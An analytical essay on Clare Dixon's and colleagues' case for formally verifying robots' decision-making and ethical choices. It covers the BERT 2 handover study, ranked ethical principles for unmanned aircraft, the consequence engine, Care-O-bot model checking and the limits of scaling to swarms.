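# Clare Dixon's case for formally verifying what robots decide, including their ethical choices

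## Dixon's argument, and why it concerns decisions rather than sensing

Formal verification means checking mathematically that a model or program meets its requirements in all its possible behaviours. For more than a decade, a group of computer scientists at the Universities of Liverpool and Manchester has tried to apply it to autonomous robots, which choose their actions without a person directing each one. The group proposes that engineers write the rules for a robot's high-level choices, including ethical and legal rules, as exact logical statements, and then check those statements against everything a model of the robot could do.

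Clare Dixon is one of the group's senior members. She worked at Liverpool from 2001 to 2020 and is now a professor of computer science at Manchester, where, according to her university profile, she leads the Autonomy and Verification research group. Her background is in theorem proving for temporal and modal logics, which are formal languages for reasoning about time and about concepts such as knowledge and belief. She began working on robots later, and in 2013 she and fellow computer scientist Michael Fisher led Liverpool's part of Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, a publicly funded project that the University of Liverpool announced in *Making robots more trustworthy* (2013).

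Dixon's only general statement as sole author is an invited talk, *Verifying Autonomous Robots* (2020). She co-wrote the group's studies of robot assistants and a survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), which a journal published in 2019. She also co-wrote *Towards Robots for Social Engagement* (Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, 2017), on robots that deal with the public, and *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021). She did not co-write the fullest defence of checking decisions, *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), or the work in which Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) urged policymakers to demand transparent and verifiable decision-making.

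None of these texts lays out the whole argument in order. Assembled from them, it has six premises:

1. Robots will make choices that people used to make.
2. Testing and simulation alone cannot cover enough of the situations a robot may meet.
3. Engineers can isolate the part of the software that makes the choices, and inspect it.
4. Engineers can state ethical and legal requirements formally.
5. The check remains feasible for realistic robots.
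6. Regulators can use the result.

This section tests the first three.

### Specifications, models and proofs

A formal specification is a requirement written in a logical language with an exact meaning. The ordinary English requirement "The robot shall hand over the object when the person is ready" leaves open what counts as ready and how long the robot may take. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification was the right one and that the system serves its users. In her talk, Dixon phrases these as "Are we building the system right?" and "Are we building the right system?" A robot can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification describes behavior that nobody wanted.

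Temporal logic is the language in which Dixon's group writes most of its specifications. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, chiefly □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A simplified version of one formula from the group's work on a robot that hands objects to people runs:

□ (sensors_ok ⇒ ◇ released)

In words, this formula means "It is always the case that, if the sensor readings are all right, then eventually the robot releases the object." The left-hand side refers to the readings that the robot's software has recorded, not to the person.

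In model checking, an engineer gives a tool a property, such as the formula above, and a model, which is a finite description of the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The tool automatically explores every reachable state in the model, then either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. The search covers only the states in the model, and a real robot can get into states that the model leaves out.

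### Robots that choose, and the limits of testing

Many of today's robots are safe partly because their abilities are limited. Dixon's examples are welding and paint-spraying robots, which move in a fixed area and have little contact with people, and small household machines such as vacuum cleaners. Her lecture abstract, *Towards Verification of Domestic Autonomous Robot Assistants*, describes a new generation of assistants that move more freely and decide between alternatives. Fisher describes the change more precisely in an article for the University of Liverpool, using the example of an aircraft. An autopilot keeps the aircraft on a path, while a human pilot chooses the path and decides when to divert. The public starts to worry when software takes over those decisions.

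The forecast that robots will take over such choices is presented with little data. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes the same forecast more confidently, predicting greater decision-making power across a wider range of domains. The argument requires only that some robots make choices that could hurt someone, and a robot that decides when to let go of a heavy object already does.

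The claim about testing is more open to dispute. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that tests and simulations take a long time and cover only part of a program's state space, so nobody can infer from them how the whole program behaves. Field tests can also endanger people and hardware. In the published abstract of her 2020 talk, Dixon adds that assurance in advance is desirable because some robots will work in places hazardous to humans, where they are hard to reach if they malfunction.

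The survey also cites evidence on the other side. Using a crude simulation, Sotiropoulos and colleagues reproduced all but one of 33 bugs found in field tests of a robot. Luckcuck and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign for formal methods too, since a rough formal model might do as well as a rough simulator, but the result supports simulation at least as strongly. Still, reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unsuspected one, and only finding unsuspected bugs would show that testing is enough.

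The premise that no finite set of tests covers everything is literally true, but this does not mean that a formal model covers what the tests miss.

### The decision layer

In her 2020 talk, Dixon assumes that a robot's software has two parts. A decision layer selects goals, plans and actions, and a control system beneath it senses, moves and reacts, for instance to avoid obstacles. Her group aims to "represent and (formally) verify the decision making layer", she writes, and "we don't deal with low level control such as movement".

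Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain why separating decisions from movement and sensing makes an exhaustive check possible. Movement and sensing involve continuous quantities, with a huge and perhaps infinite number of possibilities. The decision layer chooses among a limited number of options, using yes-or-no alerts from the control system about whether some threshold has been reached. It rarely works with exact sensor values. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to the destination, and the decision layer acts only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

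They would build that layer as a rational agent, a decision program that represents its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so that an engineer can inspect its reasons. Their toy example is a rule for eating. If the agent's goal is to eat, and it believes it has money but no food, it sets the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. Anyone who reads the rule can see why the agent went to the shop. They also note that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque.

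When they check such an agent, they have the model checker supply every possible combination of incoming information. The result therefore holds whatever the sensors report, but it does not show whether the reports are true.

Fisher defends this limit by distinguishing intended from accidental harm. He argues that nobody can show that a robot will never hurt someone by accident, because its surroundings are too complex and uncertain, but that it may well be possible to prove that it never intends harm. He, Dennis and Webster compare this to how we judge people, whose behaviour we call safe if they considered what they knew and competently chose the safest course they could see. In later slides, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher divides trustworthiness into reliability and beneficial intent, and expects verification to help especially with intent.

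Meaning harm has a narrow sense here, because an intention in these programs is a goal that the software is currently pursuing, stored where an engineer can read it. The property Fisher, Dennis and Webster have in mind is that the agent never adopts a goal as an intention if it believes the goal will eventually lead to something bad. This is a real guarantee, and no one can obtain it for a human pilot, but it depends on what the programmers let the agent's beliefs describe. For example, a program that cannot represent a falling object will never intend to drop one on somebody's foot, but proving this would provide very little assurance.

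There is little evidence about how common a separable decision layer is in real robots. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, asked how common the design was, Fisher said he had only anecdotal information. Engineers in aerospace and the car industry had told him that its use was growing. He was unsure whether robotics was moving the same way, though he saw a trend towards adding a "governor" that assesses proposed actions before the robot takes them. He also said that the group meant to keep the rational agent as small as possible, because proof scales badly. Dixon's 2020 wording is consistent with this, since she "assumes" the separation when describing her method and "advocates" it in her conclusions. The premise works best as advice to designers. A robot whose software runs from camera image to arm movement in a single neural network has no such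 layer to take out and check, and Dixon lists systems that learn among her open problems.

### The table-leg handover

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016), which Dixon and Fisher co-wrote, is the study that best shows what the separation does and does not achieve. It came out of the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project. In the scenario, BERT 2, an upper-body humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person confirms, looks at the leg and pulls gently on it.

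BERT 2 then has to decide whether to let go of the leg. Its software determines three things: whether the person is looking at the leg (gaze), whether they are taking its weight (pressure), and whether their hand is on it (location). The robot should let go if all three conditions hold within a time limit, and otherwise keep its grip.

The team required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a hypothetical factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory. They then applied three methods. For formal verification, they wrote about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability that a property holds, whereas an ordinary model checker reports only whether it holds. The model was a set of probabilistic timed automata, which are state machines whose steps have probabilities and take time. Its nine modules covered the robot, its three sensors, the person, the person's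 gaze, pressure and hand location, and a clock. The team had no measurements, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. They also assumed that the person was attentive and always did the right thing.

PRISM gave a success rate of 99.9995%, which satisfies both requirements comfortably.

Next the team ran the robot's actual control code in a physics simulator. The leg sometimes fell out of the gripper, which nobody had thought to model, and only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. Grip failures were less common on the real robot, with 3 in 100 attempts to grasp and carry the leg.

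Ten volunteers, eight of them with a background in robotics, then tested the handover. They practised until they had managed three handovers in a row and then did ten each. Of the 100 attempts, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, and in the other ten cases it did not let go when the person was ready. Seven of those ten failures came from a wrong pressure reading, apparently because the person pulled more gently than others did. The other three came from a wrong location reading, because the motion-tracking system had briefly lost the leg.

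When the team put the measured error rates into the formal model, the result hardly changed, because the model let the robot reread its sensors for up to 100 seconds and one bad reading did no harm. The measured rates, however, were errors per handover. Once the team allowed each sensor a single reading, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the dropped legs brought it to 88.2%. A further 500 simulated runs, with the simulator now tuned to the trials, gave 87.8% and exposed one crash in the control code. Adding that crash to the model brought its success rate to 88.0%. The robot met the 60% requirement but failed the 95% one. The failure is unlikely to be bad luck, because a standard 95% confidence interval around 88 successes in 100 extends from about 80% to 93%, which is below 95%.

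The agreement between 88.0%, 87.8% and 88%, which Webster and colleagues present as corroboration, is weaker evidence than it looks. The final PRISM figure equals the product of four measured rates, for correct pressure readings, correct location readings, a secure grip and no crash: 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880. Three of the four came from the same trials that the figure is supposed to corroborate. Webster and colleagues concede that the experiments alone would have given a similar value. The formal model did contribute a set of assumptions explicit enough to be visibly wrong, so the team had to find out why the numbers disagreed.

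The crash is the study's best evidence that physical trials cover too little. If it really happens once in 500 runs, 100 trials had less than a one-in-five chance of showing it. But a larger batch of simulations revealed it, and a proof would not have, because the crash could not occur in the first formal model.

### A right decision on a wrong reading

Even when a robot's decisions have been verified, a correct decision based on a false sensor reading can still do harm, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept. They describe a rescue robot that searches an area after an earthquake, and they verify that whenever it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Its sensors may miss a survivor under the rubble. They do not count that as an error in the robot, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. They treat checking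 the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate task that needs other techniques.

The handover study shows the size of the gap. One requirement was that if the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object. In the tuned simulations, the automatic check counted the human as ready when the sensors indicated it, and BERT 2 passed in all 446 cases. In the trials, observers judged readiness by watching the person, and BERT 2 passed in 88 of 98. The ten failures were the ten trials in which the sensors misread the person, and in each one BERT 2 decided correctly given the reading it had.

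Dixon replies that formal verification was never supposed to work alone. Her 2020 talk recommends a "suite" of techniques, with simulation and experiments on real robots alongside model checking. In her example, the handover, the dropped legs were found in simulation and the false readings in the trials. She adds that formal verification may be the wrong tool for requirements about speed or closeness. The study supports this, since the PRISM model contained no speeds or distances, and the recorded trials showed the robot breaking its initial speed limit in 20 of 98 runs (the figure in the paper's text is 78, which is the number of passes in its own table).

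This answers much of the objection. The combined methods found and measured the sensing errors, and overturned a formal result that would have passed the robot for factory use. But the assurance for the robot as a whole is now statistical and only as good as the trials behind it, and the proof holds in full only for the decision rule.

The suite has not yet provided useful evidence about the more dangerous kind of error, though. Every wrong reading in the trials was a false negative, which left the robot holding a leg that it could safely have released. A false positive would make it release a leg that nobody was holding. To protect people's feet, one requirement says that the robot shall not hand over the object if the human is not ready. PRISM calculated a probability of 1.0 that this requirement would hold, but the modelled person always behaved correctly and the team had set the rate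 of false positives to zero. They chose zero because the trials had produced no false positives, which were impossible there because the person was ready in all 100 trials. The simulations covered the requirement 53 times without a failure, but they again relied on the sensor readings to determine whether the person was ready.

The original placeholder, a 5% chance that the pressure sensor wrongly registers a pull, gives some idea of what may be missing. At that rate, a person who looked at the leg and touched it without taking its weight would face about a one-in-twenty chance of a drop at each reading. Nobody knows the true rate. Measuring it would require volunteers who look away or let the robot keep bearing the leg's weight, and the team had told all ten of its volunteers to do the task properly.

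## Ethical choices and rules as properties to be proved

The argument's fourth premise is more ambitious than a rule for letting go of a table leg, which involves very little ethics. It holds that engineers can state ethical and legal requirements exactly enough for a model checker to test them. Dixon endorsed this premise in the 2017 paper on social robots that she co-wrote. There Cucco and colleagues argue that a robot must behave ethically and that people must be able to verify that it does. They claim only that verification can show that a system will behave ethically "given a particular ethical setting", which somebody has to supply.

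They cite two studies as evidence, both with Louise Dennis as first author and neither co-written by Dixon. In one, an unmanned aircraft chooses the least bad of several bad plans. In the other, a robot tries to keep people out of a hole.

### Ranked principles

An ethical governor blocks or ranks a robot's available actions by ethical rules. An early design, by Ronald Arkin and others for military aircraft, prohibited any plan that broke a constraint. This doesn't help when every available plan breaks one. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues instead let the agent break a principle, but only when its other options are worse. The same four people set out the approach as a theoretical framework in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

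The designers begin with a short list of abstract principles ranked by seriousness. In the 2013 version, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. They translate the list into concrete outcomes for each phase of flight, because the consequences of a movement depend on the phase. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. Each outcome has a number, and a higher number means a more serious breach.

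In normal flight the agent uses ordinary plans, which the team assumes are ethical and already verified against the Rules of the Air, the traffic regulations for pilots. The ranking matters only when the agent has no plan left or its plan is not working. The agent then requests alternatives from a separate route planner, which labels each one with the concerns it risks breaching.

The agent chooses between plans by comparing their most serious breaches first, working down the ranks if two plans tie. For example, when fuel runs low, the planner offers three places to land: a field with people in it, a field with power lines, and an empty public road. Landing in the field with people involves a breach of rank 5, while each of the other options involves a breach of rank 4. The field with power lines also involves a breach of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

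Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan breaches a concern, not how badly. A slight risk of hitting another aircraft therefore counts as much as a near-certain collision, and both rank as worse than any amount of lesser damage.

### The aircraft and the intruder

The team drew its test cases from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the case they verified, an unmanned aircraft meets another aircraft head-on. The Rules of the Air tell it to turn right, and it does, but the intruder stays on a collision course. All the agent's own plans obey the rules and would only turn it right again, so it asks for alternatives. A hard-coded stand-in for the planner returns three:

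| Plan | Concerns it risks breaching, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent first tries turning left, which breaks only a traffic rule, but the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans, returning to base and making an emergency landing, now both involve a breach of rank 4. The agent returns to base because an emergency landing would add two more breaches.

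For the proof, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so that the model checker covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. They proved one property for each concern. With the names spelled out, the one for collisions with aircraft is:

□ (B concern(hit_aircraft) ⇒ B others_violate(hit_aircraft))

Here B means "the agent believes". The formula requires that whenever the chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every plan the agent has not yet tried. The properties for the lesser concerns require that if the chosen plan breaches one of them, every untried plan breaches something at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

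These four properties do not quite prove that the agent always picks the best plan. All four would still hold if it had chosen the emergency landing over the return to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the properties ignore additional breaches. Specifying "the least bad plan" formally takes more care than it might seem, even in a 54-state model. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish the full result. In her 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis describes a broader check, in which the agent faced unnamed plans with every combination of breaches.

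The agent in the 2016 paper picks the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs", and, as with the rescue robot, those beliefs may be wrong.

### Writing down a rule of the air

The turn-right rule shows what happens to a legal requirement when engineers formalise it. A first attempt in temporal logic might be:

□ (head_on ⇒ ◇ turn_right)

This is too weak, because ◇ sets no deadline and an aircraft that turned after the collision would comply. A deadline is easy to add, but "head-on" is harder to make exact. In the team's program it is a single yes-or-no belief from a detect-and-avoid sensor, so whoever configures the sensor decides which angles and distances count. "Avoiding a collision" is also loosely defined. The program treats that goal as achieved once the agent no longer believes that an intruder is approaching head-on, which can happen because the intruder has turned away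 or because the sensor has stopped reporting.

The ranking also determines when the aircraft may break the law. Breaking either of the rules of the air has rank 2, which is less serious than hitting another aircraft or something on the ground, so the agent will break them to avoid a crash. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) argue more generally, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, that an autonomous system may have to break legal or professional rules to save a life, and that verification is needed to make sure it does so only for good ethical reasons.

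### The robot and the hole

Their own study concerns a governor that predicts harm. Alan Winfield and others had built a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to a robot and scores the outcome for everyone involved. In their example, being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, even if that means bumping into them. In trials with small robots playing the humans, the engine saved a lone "human" every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

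Trials cannot show that the engine always picks the most ethical option, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote it in a form that a model checker could analyse. They placed it in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. At every turn, each human had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot always has a safe path to a person it believes to be in danger, that person does not fall in.

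The team then used PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the handover study, to calculate how often people fell. One person never fell, while the other fell with a probability of about 72%. Dennis and colleagues trace this to the robot's first move, to the far corner, which was the closest safe point to its goal. That move left the hole between the robot and the second person. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it did not reject the move. The robot obeyed its ethical rule at every step, but by the time the rule required a rescue, the robot could no longer carry one out.

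Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. It had to choose among four abstract actions, and the model checker tried every combination of four possible outcomes for each action. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 sets of inputs in total. Whenever the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, the other three actions would have done so too. The team does not report how long the check took, but it built the whole prototype in less than a week.

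In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the idea to physical NAO humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human walking towards a dangerous object. They used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test code, but stressed that the laws are not a viable code of ethics and that there is no agreed code. The model checker gave the decision module every possible result of comparisons such as "task 1 keeps the human further from danger than task 2". It confirmed that the module put the laws in the right order.

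In the running robot, however, those comparisons depend on thresholds. The module used in the trials treated two tasks as equally good for the human if both kept the human more than 1.5 metres from the danger. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds determine part of the robot's ethics, and that a higher threshold for the robot's own safety could make it more likely to protect itself. The proof does not cover the thresholds, so an engineer could change how much risk the robot accepts for a person without invalidating the proof.

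### When the ranking is wrong

A proof that an agent follows its ranking does not show that the ranking is right. In an example from the 2013 aircraft paper, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left over the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or go straight on towards a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft has the gravest rank, and the agent turns left. The printed program listing gives the same four ranks in reverse order. This is presumably a slip, but an agent with the printed ranking would go straight on, and a model checker using the same ranking would report no violation.

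One remedy is to have the people affected by the system check and approve the ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that this is not enough, citing a mistake of their own. They had helped to build a smart home that followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology. It allows an action with both good and bad effects only if, among other conditions, the bad effect is not the means to the good one. In their example, a fire breaks out when it is dark, and the house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

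The house did not evacuate people because the doctrine ruled the plan out. Turning on the lights would let people see their way out to safety, so the small cost of the lights counted as a means to the rescue. Each number looks reasonable, and many people would have approved them. The designers could not agree on a fix, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the electricity as a side effect of the lights.

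They conclude that two kinds of property are worth proving. One is that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, which is what the aircraft and consequence-engine proofs address. The other is that the program gives the right answer in situations where people already know what the right answer is. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), proved a property of this second kind for two other versions of the smart home:

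□ (B fire ⇒ ◇ D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted the action. The property does not mention values or theories, so it can expose a bad set of values. But it requires only an attempt, so a house that gave the order in total darkness would satisfy it. Someone also has to think of the fire in advance to write the property. Dennis and Fisher accept that checking such properties is closer to validation than to verification.

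Recent work from outside the group supports the distinction. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation...*, wrote rules for a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot applies them to the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate a risk of harm, and then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again now. A formal check found no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. But a comparison with a reference model, which domain experts are meant to supply, showed that the rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and lacked a rule that depended on them. After Dyoub and Lisi fixed this, one of two test cases still failed.

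Dyoub and Lisi also disagree more fundamentally with the ranking method, because they hold that ethics is a matter of degree. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This would let a robot treat a small risk differently from a large one, which the aircraft agent cannot do, but the designers would have to justify many more numbers.

### Whose ethics, and in which situations

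There is now little doubt that engineers can formalise some ethical principles, but deciding which ones to formalise is harder. *Formal Raising* (2026) lists newer examples of such formalisation alongside the aircraft work. Priya and Rao apply a logic of obligation and time to loan decisions and to COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending. Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and model-check the result.

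Cucco and colleagues expect regulators and standards bodies to set most of a robot's ethical requirements. Manufacturers may add codes that do not contradict these, and users may add their own preferences. This division does not remove the disagreements. In the 2021 smart-home study, a parent wants noisy children kept quiet. A utilitarian house, which adds up benefits, turns on the games console whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. A Kantian house, which may not use someone merely as a means, turns it on only for the presents, because then the children benefit too. Both houses passed the fire check, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

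In the paper's ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask whose ethics the designers capture, whom they leave out, and when society's values should override a user's. They call their method one piece of a solution that also needs philosophy, psychology and social science.

A ranking of outcomes may also fail to settle a choice. The 2013 paper assumes that the designers know every context and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, one may rank outcome B as worse than A and the other may rank C as worse than A, which leaves the agent no way to compare B with C. The 2021 study allows overlapping contexts but requires that they never give the same outcome different values, so it rules out conflicts rather than resolving them. Nallur's survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), objects that model checkers cannot keep up with changing situations in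 real time, and that several agents may be acting, with different views of what is ethical. The smart-home method partly answers the objection about speed by checking all sequences of the known contexts in advance, but it does not help with a context that nobody foresaw.

A further objection is that a machine able to weigh harm can also be made to cause it. In the consequence engine, swapping the scores for "safe" and "in the hole" would make the robot favour actions that leave people in the hole. A proof that the engine picks the lowest score would still go through. The property that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proved, which refers explicitly to the hole, would no longer hold, but the failure would show up only if somebody ran the check again after the change. Dennis and colleagues concede that their techniques could encode unethical behaviour just as well, but reply that a clear, readable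 encoding makes it harder to deploy a deliberately unethical system. This reply has some force against a manufacturer whose code outsiders can inspect, but less against the hackers whom Cucco and colleagues worry about, since a proof about the original program does not cover an altered copy.

### From right and wrong to responsibility

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, doubts that behavioural tests can show that a machine is ethical. He argues that to respect norms, an agent must act intentionally, understand the norms, answer for its actions and bear the consequences, and that current AI systems do none of this. The group's proofs go beyond outward behaviour because they examine the beliefs and rankings behind each choice, but having these does not make a system accountable. Dennis and Fisher agree that these systems are not full moral agents, and conclude that whoever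 develops or deploys them must ensure that their reasoning is ethical.

The group has since begun to look beyond rankings. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* project with the University of Leeds is based on the view that simple principles such as good and bad or right and wrong are "insufficient to capture high-level autonomous decision-making". It aims to develop an account of responsibility that philosophers can justify, engineers can implement and model checkers can verify. Dennis gives a practical reason in her slides, which is that ordinary people manage to act morally without much use of philosophical theories.

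Responsibility might suit cases like that of the second person in the grid. A ranking applies to one choice at a time, and the robot broke no rule when it moved to the far corner. A robot with an ongoing responsibility for that person's safety would have had a reason to stay within reach.

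## How far the method scales

The argument's fifth premise is that the check remains feasible for realistic robots. The aircraft agent's model had only 54 states, and the robot that guarded the hole moved on a grid of only 25 squares. The group's best evidence comes from a home assistant whose rules other researchers had written for experiments with people, without trying to make the rules easy to verify.

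### The fridge door

The Care-O-bot is a commercially available "robot butler" with an arm, a tray and a synthesised voice. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire ran one in a suburban house with sensors that detected, for example, whether the fridge was open or someone was on the sofa. The robot's decision layer was a list of 31 behaviours, each with conditions for starting and a sequence of actions. Only one behaviour ran at a time. If several could start, the one with the highest priority ran, on a scale from 0 to 90. A more urgent behaviour could interrupt some behaviours, but others always finished.

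One behaviour starts when the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the user. The robot goes to the living room and announces that the fridge door is open. This behaviour has priority 60 and nothing can interrupt it.

Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, translated the rules by hand into input for the model checker NuSMV. They let the sensor values change freely at any moment. The resulting model had 130,593 reachable states. With the names simplified, their first property was:

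□ ((fridge_open ∧ ¬user_told) ⇒ ◇ (in_living_room ∧ ◇ says_fridge_open))

In the formula, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula requires that whenever the fridge is open and the user has not been told, the robot eventually reaches the living room and later makes its announcement. NuSMV took 11.1 seconds to find the formula false. Dixon and colleagues explain that the robot may instead run a more urgent behaviour, such as answering the doorbell (priority 70).

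The property fails only if the robot never makes the announcement. A single ring of the doorbell is not enough, because the robot could still deal with the fridge after the door. The announcement never comes if the bell rings again every time the robot is free, which is unlikely, or if somebody shuts the fridge while the robot is at the door, which is harmless. A person therefore still has to decide whether a "false" from a model checker matters.

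The second property adds the condition that the robot has already selected the fridge behaviour. This property is true because nothing can then stop the robot from finishing, and NuSMV verified it in 12.3 seconds.

Each of the seven properties in the paper took between 6 and 13 seconds to check on an ordinary PC with 4 GB of memory, so computing time was no obstacle. It is less clear that the checks were worth doing. Dixon and colleagues had predicted every result, four false and three true, from their knowledge of the rules, and they found one small bug, a wrongly set flag, by reading the behaviours rather than by running the checker. In her 2020 talk, Dixon says that properties of this kind, about priorities and interruptions, at least provide a "sanity check", but that it would be better to test properties drawn from the robot's requirements.

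The model also left out people and delays of a minute or less. It tracked time in 15-minute steps for a rule about an hour without television, and finer steps would have made the model larger.

An earlier model by the same group did contain a person, who could move around, watch television or send the robot somewhere. It assumed that the doorbell never rang, and it ignored priorities and interruptions. The group proved four properties of that model, but could prove none of them once the sensors could change freely and urgent behaviours could interrupt others. The older model had at least 652,573 states, five times as many as its replacement, so a large number of states does not show that a model is realistic.

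### Building the model automatically

Translating rules by hand is slow and error-prone, and the Hertfordshire team kept changing the rules. Gainer built CRutoN, a tool that translates a database of Care-O-bot rules into NuSMV input, and described it in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, a dissertation that Dixon co-supervised. The automatically generated model gave the same results as the handmade one on the seven properties. In a full translation, the tool needed its user's help only once, for a behaviour with no starting conditions. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later published the tool in *CRutoN* (2017).

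The dissertation also measured how much the treatment of time matters. With CRutoN's default settings, which skip short delays, the model was about eight times smaller than the handmade one. With a setting that keeps track of those delays, it was about twice as large. One decision about time thus changed the size roughly sixteenfold, with the same robot and the same rules. (These figures count every combination of values. The handmade model had fewer reachable states than either.)

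CRutoN cannot determine what the rules mean. The robot had no formal specification, so Gainer had to analyse the rules and write to Hertfordshire to learn how the robot chose and ran its behaviours. Dixon says this understanding "took a lot of close work", and that the approach does not generalise well to robots that make decisions in other ways.

The Care-O-bot also let its users add behaviours, and each addition changed the verified program. Dixon co-wrote *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021), which compares the rules' starting conditions instead of rerunning the model checker after each addition, mainly because the checker's output is hard to explain to a householder. One behaviour overrides another if its conditions are a subset of the other's and its priority is higher. For example, an existing rule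 might send the robot to the kitchen whenever the fridge is open, with priority 30. If a user adds a rule with priority 10 that sends it to the sofa when the fridge is open and someone is sitting there, the new rule will never run, because the old rule's condition is also met and its priority is higher.

This comparison takes less than a second. Twenty people who tried the teaching system both ways rated its help in understanding how behaviours interfere at 4.45 out of 5 with the check and 3.8 without it. Technical background made no significant difference, although with 20 people only a large difference would have shown up.

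Koay and colleagues say their check is weaker than model checking. For instance, it does not treat "between 10 and 11" as part of the morning. It would also miss the conflict between the doorbell and fridge behaviours, because neither behaviour's conditions are a subset of the other's.

### Ten robots, then eleven

The Care-O-bot was a single robot, but state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains components or detail, becomes severe when there are several. Dixon has worked on swarms, which are groups of simple and often identical robots with no overall controller. In one of her examples, each robot collects objects and is always in one of five states: searching, grabbing, homing, depositing or resting. Ten such robots have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of states, and an eleventh raises the total to almost 49 million.

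If the robots are identical, an engineer can record only how many are in each state. There are 1,001 ways to divide ten robots among five states, and 1,365 ways to divide eleven. Dixon recommends these population models as long as nobody needs to identify individual robots. An engineer can use one to verify that there is always at least one robot searching, but not that robot 7 eventually deposits an object it has grabbed.

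In Dixon's diagram, a robot changes state partly according to how long it has been in its current one, so a faithful model needs a timer for each robot. If each timer had ten values, a robot would have 50 possible states and ten robots about 10¹⁷ combinations. Counting how many robots are in each state, instead of tracking each robot, would only cut that to about 63 billion, still far more than the Care-O-bot's 130,593.

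Dixon also asks how anyone can be sure that a property verified for *n* robots will hold for *n* + 1. Checking every state of a ten-robot swarm proves nothing about a swarm of eleven, where crowding, for example, might cause a new problem. Swarms appeal to engineers partly because they are supposed to keep working when individual robots fail, so the number of robots is likely to change during use. Dixon says that more abstract models can help. But they may produce counterexamples that could not occur in a real swarm, which somebody must then separate from the genuine ones.

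### Robots with no decision layer

State explosion gets worse as a system grows, but end-to-end robots raise a more basic problem because they have no decision layer to check. In these robots, a single neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, announced in 2023, was an early example. Such a network has no variable for whether the user has been told, so a formula cannot refer to it.

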